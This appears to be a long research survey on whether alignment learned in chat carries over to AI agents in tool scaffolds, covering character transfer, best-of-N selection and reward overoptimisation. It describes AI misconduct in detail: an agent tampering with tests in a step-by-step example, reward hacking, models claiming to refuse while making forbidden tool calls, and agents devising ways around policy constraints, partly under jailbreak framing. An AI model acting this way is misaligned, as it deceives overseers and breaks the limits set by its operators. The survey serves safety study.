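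Foster and colleagues, like Ross and Bagnell, assume that training and use happen in the same environment, which is the more serious limit for alignment. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a bound for cases where the two environments differ. The bound multiplies the average training error by a coverage factor, which depends on how often a run visits each context compared with that context's share of the training data. Suppose that one training example in 10,000 shows an agent stuck after many failed patches, but the average deployed run gets into that situation once. If a model has a training error rate of 0.01%, all its errors could occur in that situation, and it would then make one error in the average run.

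If a context never appears in training, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Most situations involving a shell never appear in the training of a model aligned only in chat. Foster and colleagues have a good answer to the claim that a model's own errors must compound, but their theorem gives no reason to expect behaviour learned in chat to carry over to tool use.

### Principles and character

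Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish two assumptions behind alignment training. One is that good behaviour extends to new situations, and the other is that it persists when the model is given a scaffold. Either assumption needs support from evidence about what models learn.

Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), make the fullest argument for transfer in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters during its first training on text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each later training example is evidence of the Assistant's character. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code sometimes express a wish to harm people. The effect disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code, because complying is then not a sign of malice. If the account is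 right, knowing the Assistant's character should help predict what it does "in unseen situations".

In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic intends its models to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) make a related case for explaining rules. They think that good judgment with a few well-understood rules generalises better than unexplained constraints. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the user. They accept that judgment is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate.

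One of their examples is similar to the login fault. If a user asks a model to make failing tests pass and it finds no good general solution, it should tell the user instead of writing code that treats the test inputs as special cases. A rule against editing test files wouldn't cover this, but a model that understands what tests are for should avoid both.

### Evidence that traits transfer

The strongest evidence for this view comes from OpenAI. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The resulting model outperformed one with the same amount of training on the standard data alone on 44 of 53 alignment evaluations, all built independently of the new data. The average gain was 9.1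 percentage points. Thirty improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations.

In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On impossible coding tasks, where the only way to pass is to cheat, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A caring answer to a patient looks little like an honest answer about code, so the improvement is hard to explain as copying responses.

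The broader mix also reduced deceptive tool use, although the added data didn't train for good behaviour with tools. This result is the closest of these to a move from chat to agents, but both models also trained on OpenAI's standard mixture, so it doesn't isolate the effect of chat training. Character also seems to explain only part of a model's conduct, since scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only about 0.11 across OpenAI's models. If one underlying character governed everything, a model that did well on one evaluation would usually do well on the others.

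Smaller studies find transfer between topics. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on safe responses from one category, such as harassment, and it became safer in others. They wrote the responses according to four ethical outlooks. The outlook that did best after broad training didn't always transfer best after narrow training, so developers may need to test transfer directly. Bad traits also transfer. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models fine-tuned to be sycophantic in one domain were also sycophantic in unrelated ones.

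A post on the forum LessWrong, *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, describes a direct test in an agent loop. The test used three small models, each fine-tuned into ten personas such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. A classifier tried to identify the persona from the model's writing, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.09. It scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on chat replies, but only 0.29 to 0.55 on emails the same models sent as agents. The post attributes most of the drop to the scaffold and some to the email format, based on a further check in which the models drafted the emails without the agent setup.

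The result shows that a trained style can fade in a scaffold without disappearing. It is weaker evidence about values, because a model may have good reason to drop its sarcasm in a work email but not its honesty. The classifier was trained on chat replies, so it might be less reliable on emails.

### What the character view predicts

If character carries over, a model that won't deceive a user in chat shouldn't deceive one when running commands in a shell, and training on a narrow set of good examples should improve conduct in very different tasks. Explaining the reasons for a behaviour should also help it transfer. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that models given the same fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which explanatory documents they trained on beforehand.

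Under this view, an agent's history can still make it behave worse. Marks and colleagues say that once a reply begins by complying with a harmful request, the model infers that the Assistant is complying and continues to comply. They also cite findings that examples in the prompt can strengthen a trait, and that emotional conversations can pull a model away from its usual character. If an agent has already hidden one failure, its history would be evidence that it is the kind of agent that hides failures.

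Honest mistakes offer a better way to tell the two views apart. Suppose researchers plant an innocent mistake on turn 3 of the login task, and it leads to a long series of failed patches. If unfamiliar situations cause misconduct, the agent should become more likely to tamper with the tests as the failures mount. If character governs its conduct, it should stay about as honest as it was at the start, because nothing in the history suggests a dishonest agent.

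Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account covers. They think much heavier reinforcement learning could produce goals that don't belong to any character, though they hadn't found their account less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially. *Model Integrity and Character*, an essay that favours training for a strong character, warns that reinforcement learning for narrow goals may cause models to drop their character entirely. A reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise trains a model for a narrow goal, so the training that makes a model a capable agent might also weaken the character that this view relies on.

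## The view that search selects rare or flawed outputs

Suppose a model's character is sound and its training covered every situation it will encounter, so that neither unfamiliar inputs nor compounding errors can arise. It may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a patch that tampers with the login tests. A user who requests a single patch will almost never get such a patch. Software that samples a thousand patches will probably produce at least one, and the selector then determines whether the user receives it. The model, prompt and history are the same in both cases, which is the main reason to treat selection as a separate cause. The argument can be worked out exactly for best-of-N.

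### What best-of-N does to the distribution

Let C(x, y) be the share of the model's own responses to prompt x that score lower than y. The probability that best-of-N returns y follows in three steps:

1. One of the N draws has to be y. There are N positions it could occupy, each with probability π(y | x).
2. The other N − 1 draws all have to score lower. Each does so with probability C(x, y), so together they contribute C(x, y)^(N−1).
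3. Multiplying these gives the distribution of selected outputs:

T(π)(y | x) = N × π(y | x) × C(x, y)^(N−1)

With N = 16, a response in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times rarer, because 16 × 0.5¹⁵ is roughly 0.0005. A response that beats 99% of the others becomes about 14 times as likely. Only the top 17% of responses gain probability. Since C is at most 1, no response can become more than N times as likely.

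The same formula gives the KL divergence from the original policy, which is the average of log(N × C^(N−1)) over the selected outputs. The value of C for a selected output is the largest of N numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and its logarithm averages −1/N. The divergence is therefore

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

or 1.84 nats at N = 16 and 5.91 nats at N = 1,000.

Both formulas assume that no two responses tie and that the same response seldom comes up twice. Many papers treated the KL formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely responses. Even if selection always returns the better one, the KL divergence is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when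 every response is very improbable, as is usual for long answers.

### A bad output with probability 0.001

The tail probability p is the chance that a single draw is bad, here 0.001. If the selector always ranks bad outputs above good ones, the user gets a bad output whenever at least one of the N draws is bad, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the selector always ranks bad outputs last, the user gets one only when all N draws are bad, which has probability p^N. If the selector's scores are unrelated to the fault, the probability stays at p.

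| Draws (N) | Bad output always ranked first | Ranking unrelated to the fault | Bad output always ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 10⁻³⁰⁰ |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ |

Search can therefore make the same model far more dangerous or far safer, depending on the selector. KL divergence is a poor measure of this risk. When the number of draws rises from 16 to 1,000, KL divergence roughly triples, but the chance of a bad output under the worst selector grows about fortyfold.

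Most real selectors fall between these extremes. Suppose the software runs the two login tests and picks at random among the patches that pass. If 30% of the model's patches are honest fixes and 0.1% tamper with the tests, the tampering patches make up 0.001/0.301 of those that pass, or about 0.3%. Drawing more patches doesn't raise that figure. If the fault is much harder to fix and only one patch in 10,000 is an honest fix, the tampering patches make up 0.001/0.0011 of those that pass, or about 91%. With 1,000 draws, the software finds a passing patch about 67% of the time, and the user receives one that tampers with the tests about 61% of the time.

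The model tampers equally often on the easy and the hard fault, but honest fixes are scarcer on the hard one, so most of the patches that pass the tests there are tampered. This complicates a prediction of the view that loops reach uncovered situations, namely that misconduct is most common in situations a capable expert seldom reaches. If a system with a selector misbehaves more on hard tasks, selection alone may be the cause. A reviewer who caught 99% of the tampered patches would reduce their share of accepted patches on the hard fault from 91% to about 9%.

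### Why training leaves the tail loosely constrained

The optimal policy under a KL penalty scales each response's probability by exp(r/β). A bad output therefore drops from one in a thousand to one in a million only if its reward is about 6.9β below that of typical responses (ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9). A reward model that doesn't detect test tampering won't give it a lower reward.

That calculation also assumes that training reaches the ideal policy, but reinforcement learning adjusts the model based on the responses sampled during training. An output with a probability of one in a million has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 samples. Training can still make that output rarer if what the model learns from other responses carries over to it. People who trust a model's character expect this kind of transfer.

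The selector has a similar weakness. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model's quality by ε², its average squared error on responses drawn from the policy. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and a selector scores 99.9% of responses correctly but gives the other 0.1% a 1 when they deserve a 0. Its ε² is only 0.001, so it looks very accurate by this measure.

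They then bound how far best-of-N can fall short of a good comparison policy. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N, because more draws make the candidates more likely to include a good response. The other part, √(N × ε²), comes from the selector's errors. With ε² = 0.001 and constants left out, this part is 0.13 at N = 16 and 1 at N = 1,000, which is the whole range of the reward.

The square root corresponds to a worst case in which the selector overrates a fraction 1/N of the responses by √(N × ε²). Best-of-N draws at least one of these about 63% of the time. The worked example is this case at N = 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that losses of this order occur in some constructed problems, so a more careful analysis couldn't remove the term. Some value of N best balances the two sources of loss, but they note that it may be impossible to know in practice, especially for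 a single prompt.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. Then they selected responses with a proxy and scored them with the large model, calling its score the gold reward.

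As N grew, the gold reward rose and later fell, even though the proxy's scores kept going up. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for two fitted constants, the gain in gold reward was

R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

This curve peaks at d = a/2b and falls back to zero at twice that distance. If the best result came at N = 16, for example, the gain would be gone by about N = 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

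"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the initial shortfall in true quality relative to the proxy score mainly to noise, since some high scores are luck. It attributes the later decline in true quality mostly to responses unlike any the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving answers. A larger policy gained less from selection but didn't overoptimise more.

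Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold reward that selection could reach grew in line with √log M, which increases by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but tests with the two larger proxies favoured √log M. Their theory implies that a selector can support a KL divergence of about log M, so the safe number of draws depends on how much data the selector was trained on. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also found the rise and fall in ordinary best-of-N. Like Huang and colleagues and *Best-of-Tails* (2026), it proposes selecting more cautiously.

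These experiments measure the overall quality of the responses, which is closer to competence than to alignment. The mathematics also applies to conduct if the true reward measures conduct.

### When more selection must eventually hurt

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-N to an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. To find out when this does harm, they rank the model's responses by proxy score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at rank u. The average true reward under best-of-N is then

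V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. As N grows, the weight N × u^(N−1) moves towards the top of the ranking. At N = 64, 47% of selected responses already come from the top 1%. The outcome depends on how true reward changes with rank at the two ends:

| At the bottom of the ranking, true reward | At the top, true reward | Effect of increasing N |
|---|---|---|
| rises with the score | rises with the score | steady improvement |
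| rises with the score | falls as the score rises | improvement, then decline |
| falls as the score rises | rises with the score | decline, then improvement |
| falls as the score rises | falls as the score rises | decline from the start |

Khalaf and colleagues call the case in the second row reward hacking. A selector can be informative over nearly all of its range and still belong in that row if it gives its very highest scores to outputs that exploit it.

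They also state that V(N) has at most one peak or trough for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a narrower result in *Whether or Where?*, that V(N) has no more turning points than Q. If the true reward has several turns, V(N) can therefore have several too. For example, suppose Q is 0 in the bottom half of the ranking, 1 from the 50th to the 90th percentile, 0.5 from the 90th to the 99th, and 0.7 above that. The average true reward is then 0.45 at N = 1, rises to 0.77 at N = 5, falls to 0.58 at N = 50 and rises again to 0.70 at N = 500.

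Gui and colleagues also work out which kinds of scoring error cause a decline. They treat the score as a bounded true reward plus random noise. If the noise is normally distributed with the same spread for all responses, more draws always help, because huge errors are so rare that real quality better explains a very high score. With Laplace noise, which produces large errors more often, the benefit levels off. With heavy-tailed noise, where huge errors are fairly common, the highest scores are mostly due to noise, and the quality of the selected response falls back to that of a random pick.

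Even normally distributed noise in reward scores can make best-of-N perform worse than random choice if the noise is larger for bad responses than for good ones. This may apply to misconduct, because a reward model has probably been trained on few examples of skilful test tampering. Its scores for such patches could therefore be unusually erratic, and best-of-N would select the ones it overrates most.

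In Gui and colleagues' experiments on existing sets of responses, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation, but those sets had only 32 responses per prompt. A flaw confined to the top 0.1% of the ranking can change the result by at most 3.2% of the reward's range at N = 32, and by up to 63% at N = 1,000. They therefore warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of responses tested.

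In a separate experiment with 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, selection clearly failed when one reward model saw only the answer. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had dropped by 6 percentage points at N = 256. When the same model also saw the question, accuracy peaked at N = 64 and did not decline significantly after that. The candidate answers were identical in both cases, so the drop came entirely from the selector.

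### Choosing how hard to select

HedgeTune, the remedy that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for the peak of V(N):

1. Collect a sample of responses that have both a proxy score and a true score, perhaps from a stronger model too expensive for everyday use.
2. Convert the proxy scores to ranks between 0 and 1.
3. Find the N at which one more draw would neither raise nor lower the average true reward, by solving ∫ Q(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0.
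4. Round N to a whole number and use it in deployment.

The method can also tune a softer form of best-of-N, which picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with the proxy made misleading on the top 5%. From about N = 50, the softer method with a tuned λ achieved an expected reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. They also tried proxies trained on simulated preferences, using 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. When true reward rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. When the proxy was always at odds with the true reward, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

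HedgeTune is less suited to rare misconduct. A calibration sample of 1,000 responses would contain one tampered patch on average, and about 37% of such samples would contain none. The method also maximises an average, so it allows a small risk of serious harm if enough other responses improve, unless the true score penalises that harm very heavily. If V(N) has several turning points, solving the equation in step 3 may give one that isn't the best.

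### Selection at every step

Gao and colleagues left beam search to future work, and the theory of tree search is less developed than that of best-of-N. But a simple case shows how the effect of selection can accumulate. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, and at each step the software samples four candidates and a critic keeps one. This requires about as much sampling as four complete runs.

Each step can move the policy by up to log 4 − 3/4, or 0.64 nats. Ten steps can move it up to 6.4 nats, about as far as best-of-N does with 1,600 complete runs. A particular run can become up to 4 times as likely at each step, or about a million times as likely over all ten.

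Suppose that tampering with the login tests takes ten steps, and that the model takes each step with probability 0.25 once it has taken the previous ones. The agent opens the test file, notes that a test looks outdated, loosens a condition, and so on. Without search, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. Best-of-4 over complete runs raises this to at most about four in a million. But if search samples four candidates at each step and the critic always prefers the tampering step, search selects that step with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68.4%, and the whole sequence with probability 0.684¹⁰, or about 2.2%. The critic might do this without making any single large error, if each tampering step looks slightly more promising than the alternatives.

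Selection at every step can also give better protection, because the critic doesn't have to recognise the whole plan. If it recognises wrong candidates at just one of the ten steps and always ranks them last, a wrong candidate survives that step only if all four are wrong, which has a probability of 0.25⁴, or 0.4%.

Beirami and colleagues extend their KL bound to best-of-N applied block by block, where the software selects among partial continuations. They report that this generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many candidates. An operator who limits only the number of candidates may therefore underestimate how strongly a tree search selects. Judging an unfinished patch is also harder than judging a finished one, because the critic has to predict how the patch will turn out.

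### Training for the procedure that will be used

InfAlign builds the selection step into training. Balashankar and colleagues start from the win rate, the probability that an output of the trained model beats an output of the reference model when both go through the same deployed procedure T. They look for the policy that maximises

win rate of T(π) against T(π_ref) − β × KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Their theorem is that, for any T, this policy is also the solution to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a different reward. If the outputs of T change smoothly with the policy, the transformed reward R satisfies

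π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp( R(x, y)/β )

R(x, y) = ∂(win rate) / ∂π(y | x), evaluated at π*

R measures how much the deployed system's win rate would improve if the model produced y slightly more often. At the best policy, any further gain in win rate is offset by the added KL divergence penalty. The same condition holds at the optimum of ordinary training on R.

Under plain sampling, R is the share of reference responses that the response y beats. Under best-of-N, a mediocre response has almost no value because the selector will discard it, while an excellent one has high value. The opposite holds for worst-of-N, where the output is the lowest-scoring of N responses. Balashankar and colleagues use worst-of-N to represent an attacker who keeps trying until the model produces something harmful.

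The equations are circular, because R depends on the best policy and the best policy depends on R, and for most procedures solving them is impractical. Best-of-N and worst-of-N depend only on how responses rank, which allowed Balashankar and colleagues to search for good transformations on a toy model and apply them to real ones. The method has four steps:

1. Draw 100 responses to each training prompt from the reference model and score them.
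2. Replace the reward of any new response by u, the share of those 100 that it beats.
3. Transform u into exp(10u) if deployment will use best-of-4, or into −exp(−10u) to defend against worst-of-4.
4. Run reinforcement learning as usual on the transformed reward.

With exp(10u), moving a response from the middle of the ranking to the 90th percentile adds 55 times as much reward as moving one from the 10th percentile to the middle. With −exp(−10u), the ratio reverses, and training concentrates on the worst responses.

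The rewards u and log u are optimal or nearly optimal under plain sampling, but in the toy calculations they were suboptimal for both best-of-4 and worst-of-4. The experiments on real models used a version of Google's PaLM 2, with a larger version as the judge. Compared with the best existing method, the win rate under best-of-N improved by up to 3% for helpful dialogue and up to 8% for summaries of Reddit posts, and the win rate under worst-of-N improved by up to 5% for harmless dialogue. The judge agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time, so small differences are uncertain.

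Of these results, only the one on harmlessness bears on alignment. The theorem matters more than the size of the gains, because it means that the best policy under plain sampling may not be the best for the system that people use. It doesn't solve the problem of a flawed selector, since it uses the same reward to select outputs and to decide which of them win. It also assumes that developers know T. Training a model for best-of-4 with exp(10u) gives little reward for improving its worst responses, which could be a problem if another company released the model in a product that samples only one response.

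### Where the three views part

The three views make different predictions about what happens when one thing changes and everything else stays the same:

| What changes | Loops reach uncovered situations | Well-learned behaviour carries over | Search selects rare or flawed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scaffold, with one draw per turn | Conduct changes, even on turn 1 | Conduct stays much the same | No effect |
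| The length of the run, with one draw per turn | Misconduct per turn rises | Misconduct per turn stays level unless the history already contains some | No effect on the rate per turn |
| The number of draws from the same prompt | No effect | Little effect, because bad outputs are extremely rare | Misconduct rises or falls, depending on the selector |
| The selector, with the same number of draws | No effect | Little effect | Can turn harm into protection |
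| The amount of alignment training in chat | Helps in chat but not much in agent runs | Helps in both | Makes bad outputs rarer, so harm takes more draws |

An experiment has to vary run length and search size separately. An agent that works for 1,000 turns with a constant 0.1% risk per turn has a 63% chance of at least one bad action. A search that draws 1,000 outputs with the same risk per draw, and picks a bad one whenever there is one, also has a 63% chance of a bad result. Researchers therefore can't tell a long run from a large search by the total number of incidents, and neither 63% figure would be evidence that the model's conduct had got worse.

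The second and third views differ mostly on the size of p, the chance that a single draw is bad. If good character reduces the chance of test tampering to one in a billion, a thousand draws are safe with almost any selector, but that isn't true if the chance is one in a thousand. Ordinary testing can't easily settle the disagreement, since showing with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million takes about three million draws with no bad outputs.

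## Does the scaffold change behaviour or only the measurement?

A new scaffold may change a model's behaviour by looping it into situations its training didn't cover, or well-learned behaviour may carry over. Researchers can test this by running one model in several scaffolds, but a scaffold can also alter the test. Suppose a safety test asks a model whether it should repair the login code or edit the failing tests, with the options marked A and B. If the scaffold gives the model the question without the options, the reply may match neither letter, and an automatic scorer may count it as unsafe. The score then falls even though the model has not become more likely to tamper with tests.

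### Refusing in words and acting anyway

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether models decline a request in words while carrying it out with a tool. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools in six regulated fields such as finance, law and drug research. The requests were for restricted data, and most used a known technique for getting around refusals. They used fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was forbidden, and pattern matching to decide whether the model's final message was a refusal.

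All six models sometimes refused and made a forbidden call in the same run. In one drug-research run, the model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but also called tools to query clinical data and export documents in ways the rules forbade. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the model to check authorisation before calling any tool, 219 of about 4,500 runs (about 5%) still combined a refusal with a forbidden call.

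The figure can be much higher as a share of refusals. Under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%), compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the safety prompt, the share ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2.

These figures are harder to interpret because the scorer reads only the last message, after the tool calls have finished. A model that opened the records, recognised the problem and then declined to pass them on therefore counts the same as one that did the job while claiming to refuse. The final message did not contain the personal data planted in the records in any of the 219 cases. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that the query is itself the violation, which is reasonable for patient records, but refusing after the query is still less serious than claiming to refuse while doing the job.

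Comparisons between the models also depend on how we count runs without tool calls. Under neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other five models in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. The paper concludes that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools. However, in four of the six fields, any call to a data-access tool counted as forbidden, so making no call was often the right response.

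Every run in this study had tools, so we can't tell from it whether a model would have refused the same request in chat. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) made that comparison with 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three. Each group put one request to a model in ordinary chat, with tools, and with tools under added pressure, such as jailbreak-style framing. Twenty fixed rules identified forbidden tool calls, such as a call with its approval field set to skip approval. Among the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, the main measure counts how many led to a forbidden call when tools were available.

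| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, forbidden call with tools | Of those, forbidden call with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of how it behaved with tools. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen made forbidden tool calls more than twice as often. Command R made few forbidden calls partly because it rarely used tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden. Safety instructions in the system prompt reduced forbidden calls for every model, but by different amounts. Compared with neutral instructions, they cut Gemma's rate from 25% to 3% and Qwen's from 63% to 39%.

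The prompts with tools also named specific tools, so some of the gap may come from the change in wording alone. The software never executed the tool calls, so the study covers a single decision, not a whole agent run.

Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, avoided the wording problem by using identical prompts and policies with and without tools. Yu tested two models on 1,500 generated scenarios in a simulated system for financial transactions. Both models always followed the rules without tools, but violation rates reached 85% when they had tools. Some violations may be mistakes, such as overlooking a spending limit. But the agents also devised ways around the constraints without adversarial prompting, which is harder to explain as carelessness. Because the study covered only two models in one simulated setting, it can't establish how large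 the effect usually is.

### The refusal signal inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also examined what happens inside the models before they answer. They built on earlier research suggesting that a single direction in a model's internal state controls whether it refuses in chat:

1. They recorded the model's internal state at one layer just before it began to answer each chat prompt. This state is a long list of numbers, or vector.
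2. They averaged these vectors over harmful prompts and over benign prompts, giving μ_harmful and μ_benign. The refusal direction is the difference between the two, scaled to length 1: r = (μ_harmful − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_benign‖.
3. For any new prompt, they measured how far the model's state extends along r. This number is the refusal signal.

In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when a harmful request came with tools than when it came as chat. The fifth, Llama, showed no significant change. In all five models, a weaker signal predicted a forbidden call. When a prompt that led to such a call was compared with one that didn't, the first had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time.

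The researchers then reset the signal in runs with tools to its value in the matching chat prompt. This stopped 90% of forbidden calls in Gemma but only 13% to 34% in the other models. Most of the runs it corrected ended with no tool call. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were forbidden. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. It also doesn't simply control refusal, since removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat.

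The gap is unlikely to be purely a scoring artefact, because these measurements show that the internal states differ before the models produce any output to score. The measurements don't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the new wording.

### When refusals in text carry over to tools

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, studied a narrower decision. They gave seven open-weight models (3 to 12 billion parameters) a harmful task and the address of a relevant web page. Each model could call a tool to fetch the page or reply without fetching it. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the tool calls they made on harmful tasks.

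Unlike the studies that count only forbidden calls, this one also scored the final answers:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

Mistral-7B gave harmful answers on about 67% of harmful tasks, the third-highest rate of the seven models. A test that counted only tool calls would have ranked it safest, because it fetched the page for only 7.8% of the tasks, the lowest rate. All of its answers after fetching the page were harmful, and so were 64.5% of its answers without fetching it, because it often answered from what it had learned in training. The overall rate is 0.078 × 1.00 + 0.922 × 0.645 ≈ 0.67.

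The same study offers direct evidence that text training can affect tool use. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 benign requests paired with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool call. On new harmful tasks, the tool-call rate fell by 61.5 percentage points for Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 19.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. All three models still fetched the page for at least 94.9% of benign tasks.

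Training damaged ordinary tool use in the other four models. Llama-3.2-3B's call rate on benign tasks dropped to 80.7%, Qwen2.5-7B repeated tool-call tokens, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool on benign tasks. Nawal and colleagues describe the experiment as a pilot, with one training run per model. It is evidence that refusals learned in text can sometimes carry over to tool calls, although some harmful calls remained even in the three successful cases. The tool could only read a page, so the result may not extend to tools that send money or delete files.

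### When the wrapper alters the test

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran a much larger comparison, with 60,112 scored responses from six models. The tests covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinion) and whether models refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and in three wrappers:

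- ReAct lets the model reason, call a tool and read the result, for up to five rounds.
- The multi-agent wrapper has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer, which the first copy may then revise.
- Map-reduce has the model split the question into parts, answer each part in a separate call and combine the answers.

Models gave safe responses 75.9% of the time when answering directly, 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% in the multi-agent wrapper and 68.6% in map-reduce. Before collecting data, Gringras decided to treat differences within 2 percentage points as negligible. The confidence intervals for the ReAct and multi-agent differences from direct answering both fell inside that margin, which is stronger evidence that these two scaffolds have a negligible effect than failing to find a difference would be.

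Map-reduce lowered the pooled score by 7.3 points, and much of that drop came from a formatting fault. Three of the four tests used multiple-choice questions, but the answer options rarely reached the separate calls that worked on each part. Gringras traced 150 runs and found the options in the input to the splitting step 75 times. They reached the first call in none of 150 cases, the second in 3 of 148 and the third in 5 of 125. The last call saw the whole question again, but it had to choose an option using answers written without them. Gringras says the discovery was an accident in an earlier forum post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*.

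Putting the options back tested this explanation. On 200 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers directly, 157 in map-reduce and 186 in map-reduce with the options restored, which recovers 91% of the loss. The same change recovered 66% of the loss for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. Missing options explain a large share of the drop in most of these models, but the restored version also told the model to consider the options, so some of the recovery may come from that instruction.

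Question format can shift scores without any scaffold. Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form:

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| General knowledge (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

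A program read the multiple-choice answers, while another model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences reflect both format and scoring. The forum post reported a 16.2-point difference on social bias, which the later paper revised to 4.8. In the same experiment, a modified wrapper that included the full question in every call hardly changed the results. On multiple-choice questions, models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 both with and without it. On open-ended questions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without.

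### Effects that the averages hide

Some of the changes Gringras found do look like changes in behaviour. The multi-agent wrapper barely changed the pooled score, but it lowered accuracy on bias questions whose answer was in the text from 84.9% to 67.9%. When the text didn't give the answer, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. The critic's instructions stressed looking for bias, which may have pushed models towards replying that they couldn't tell.

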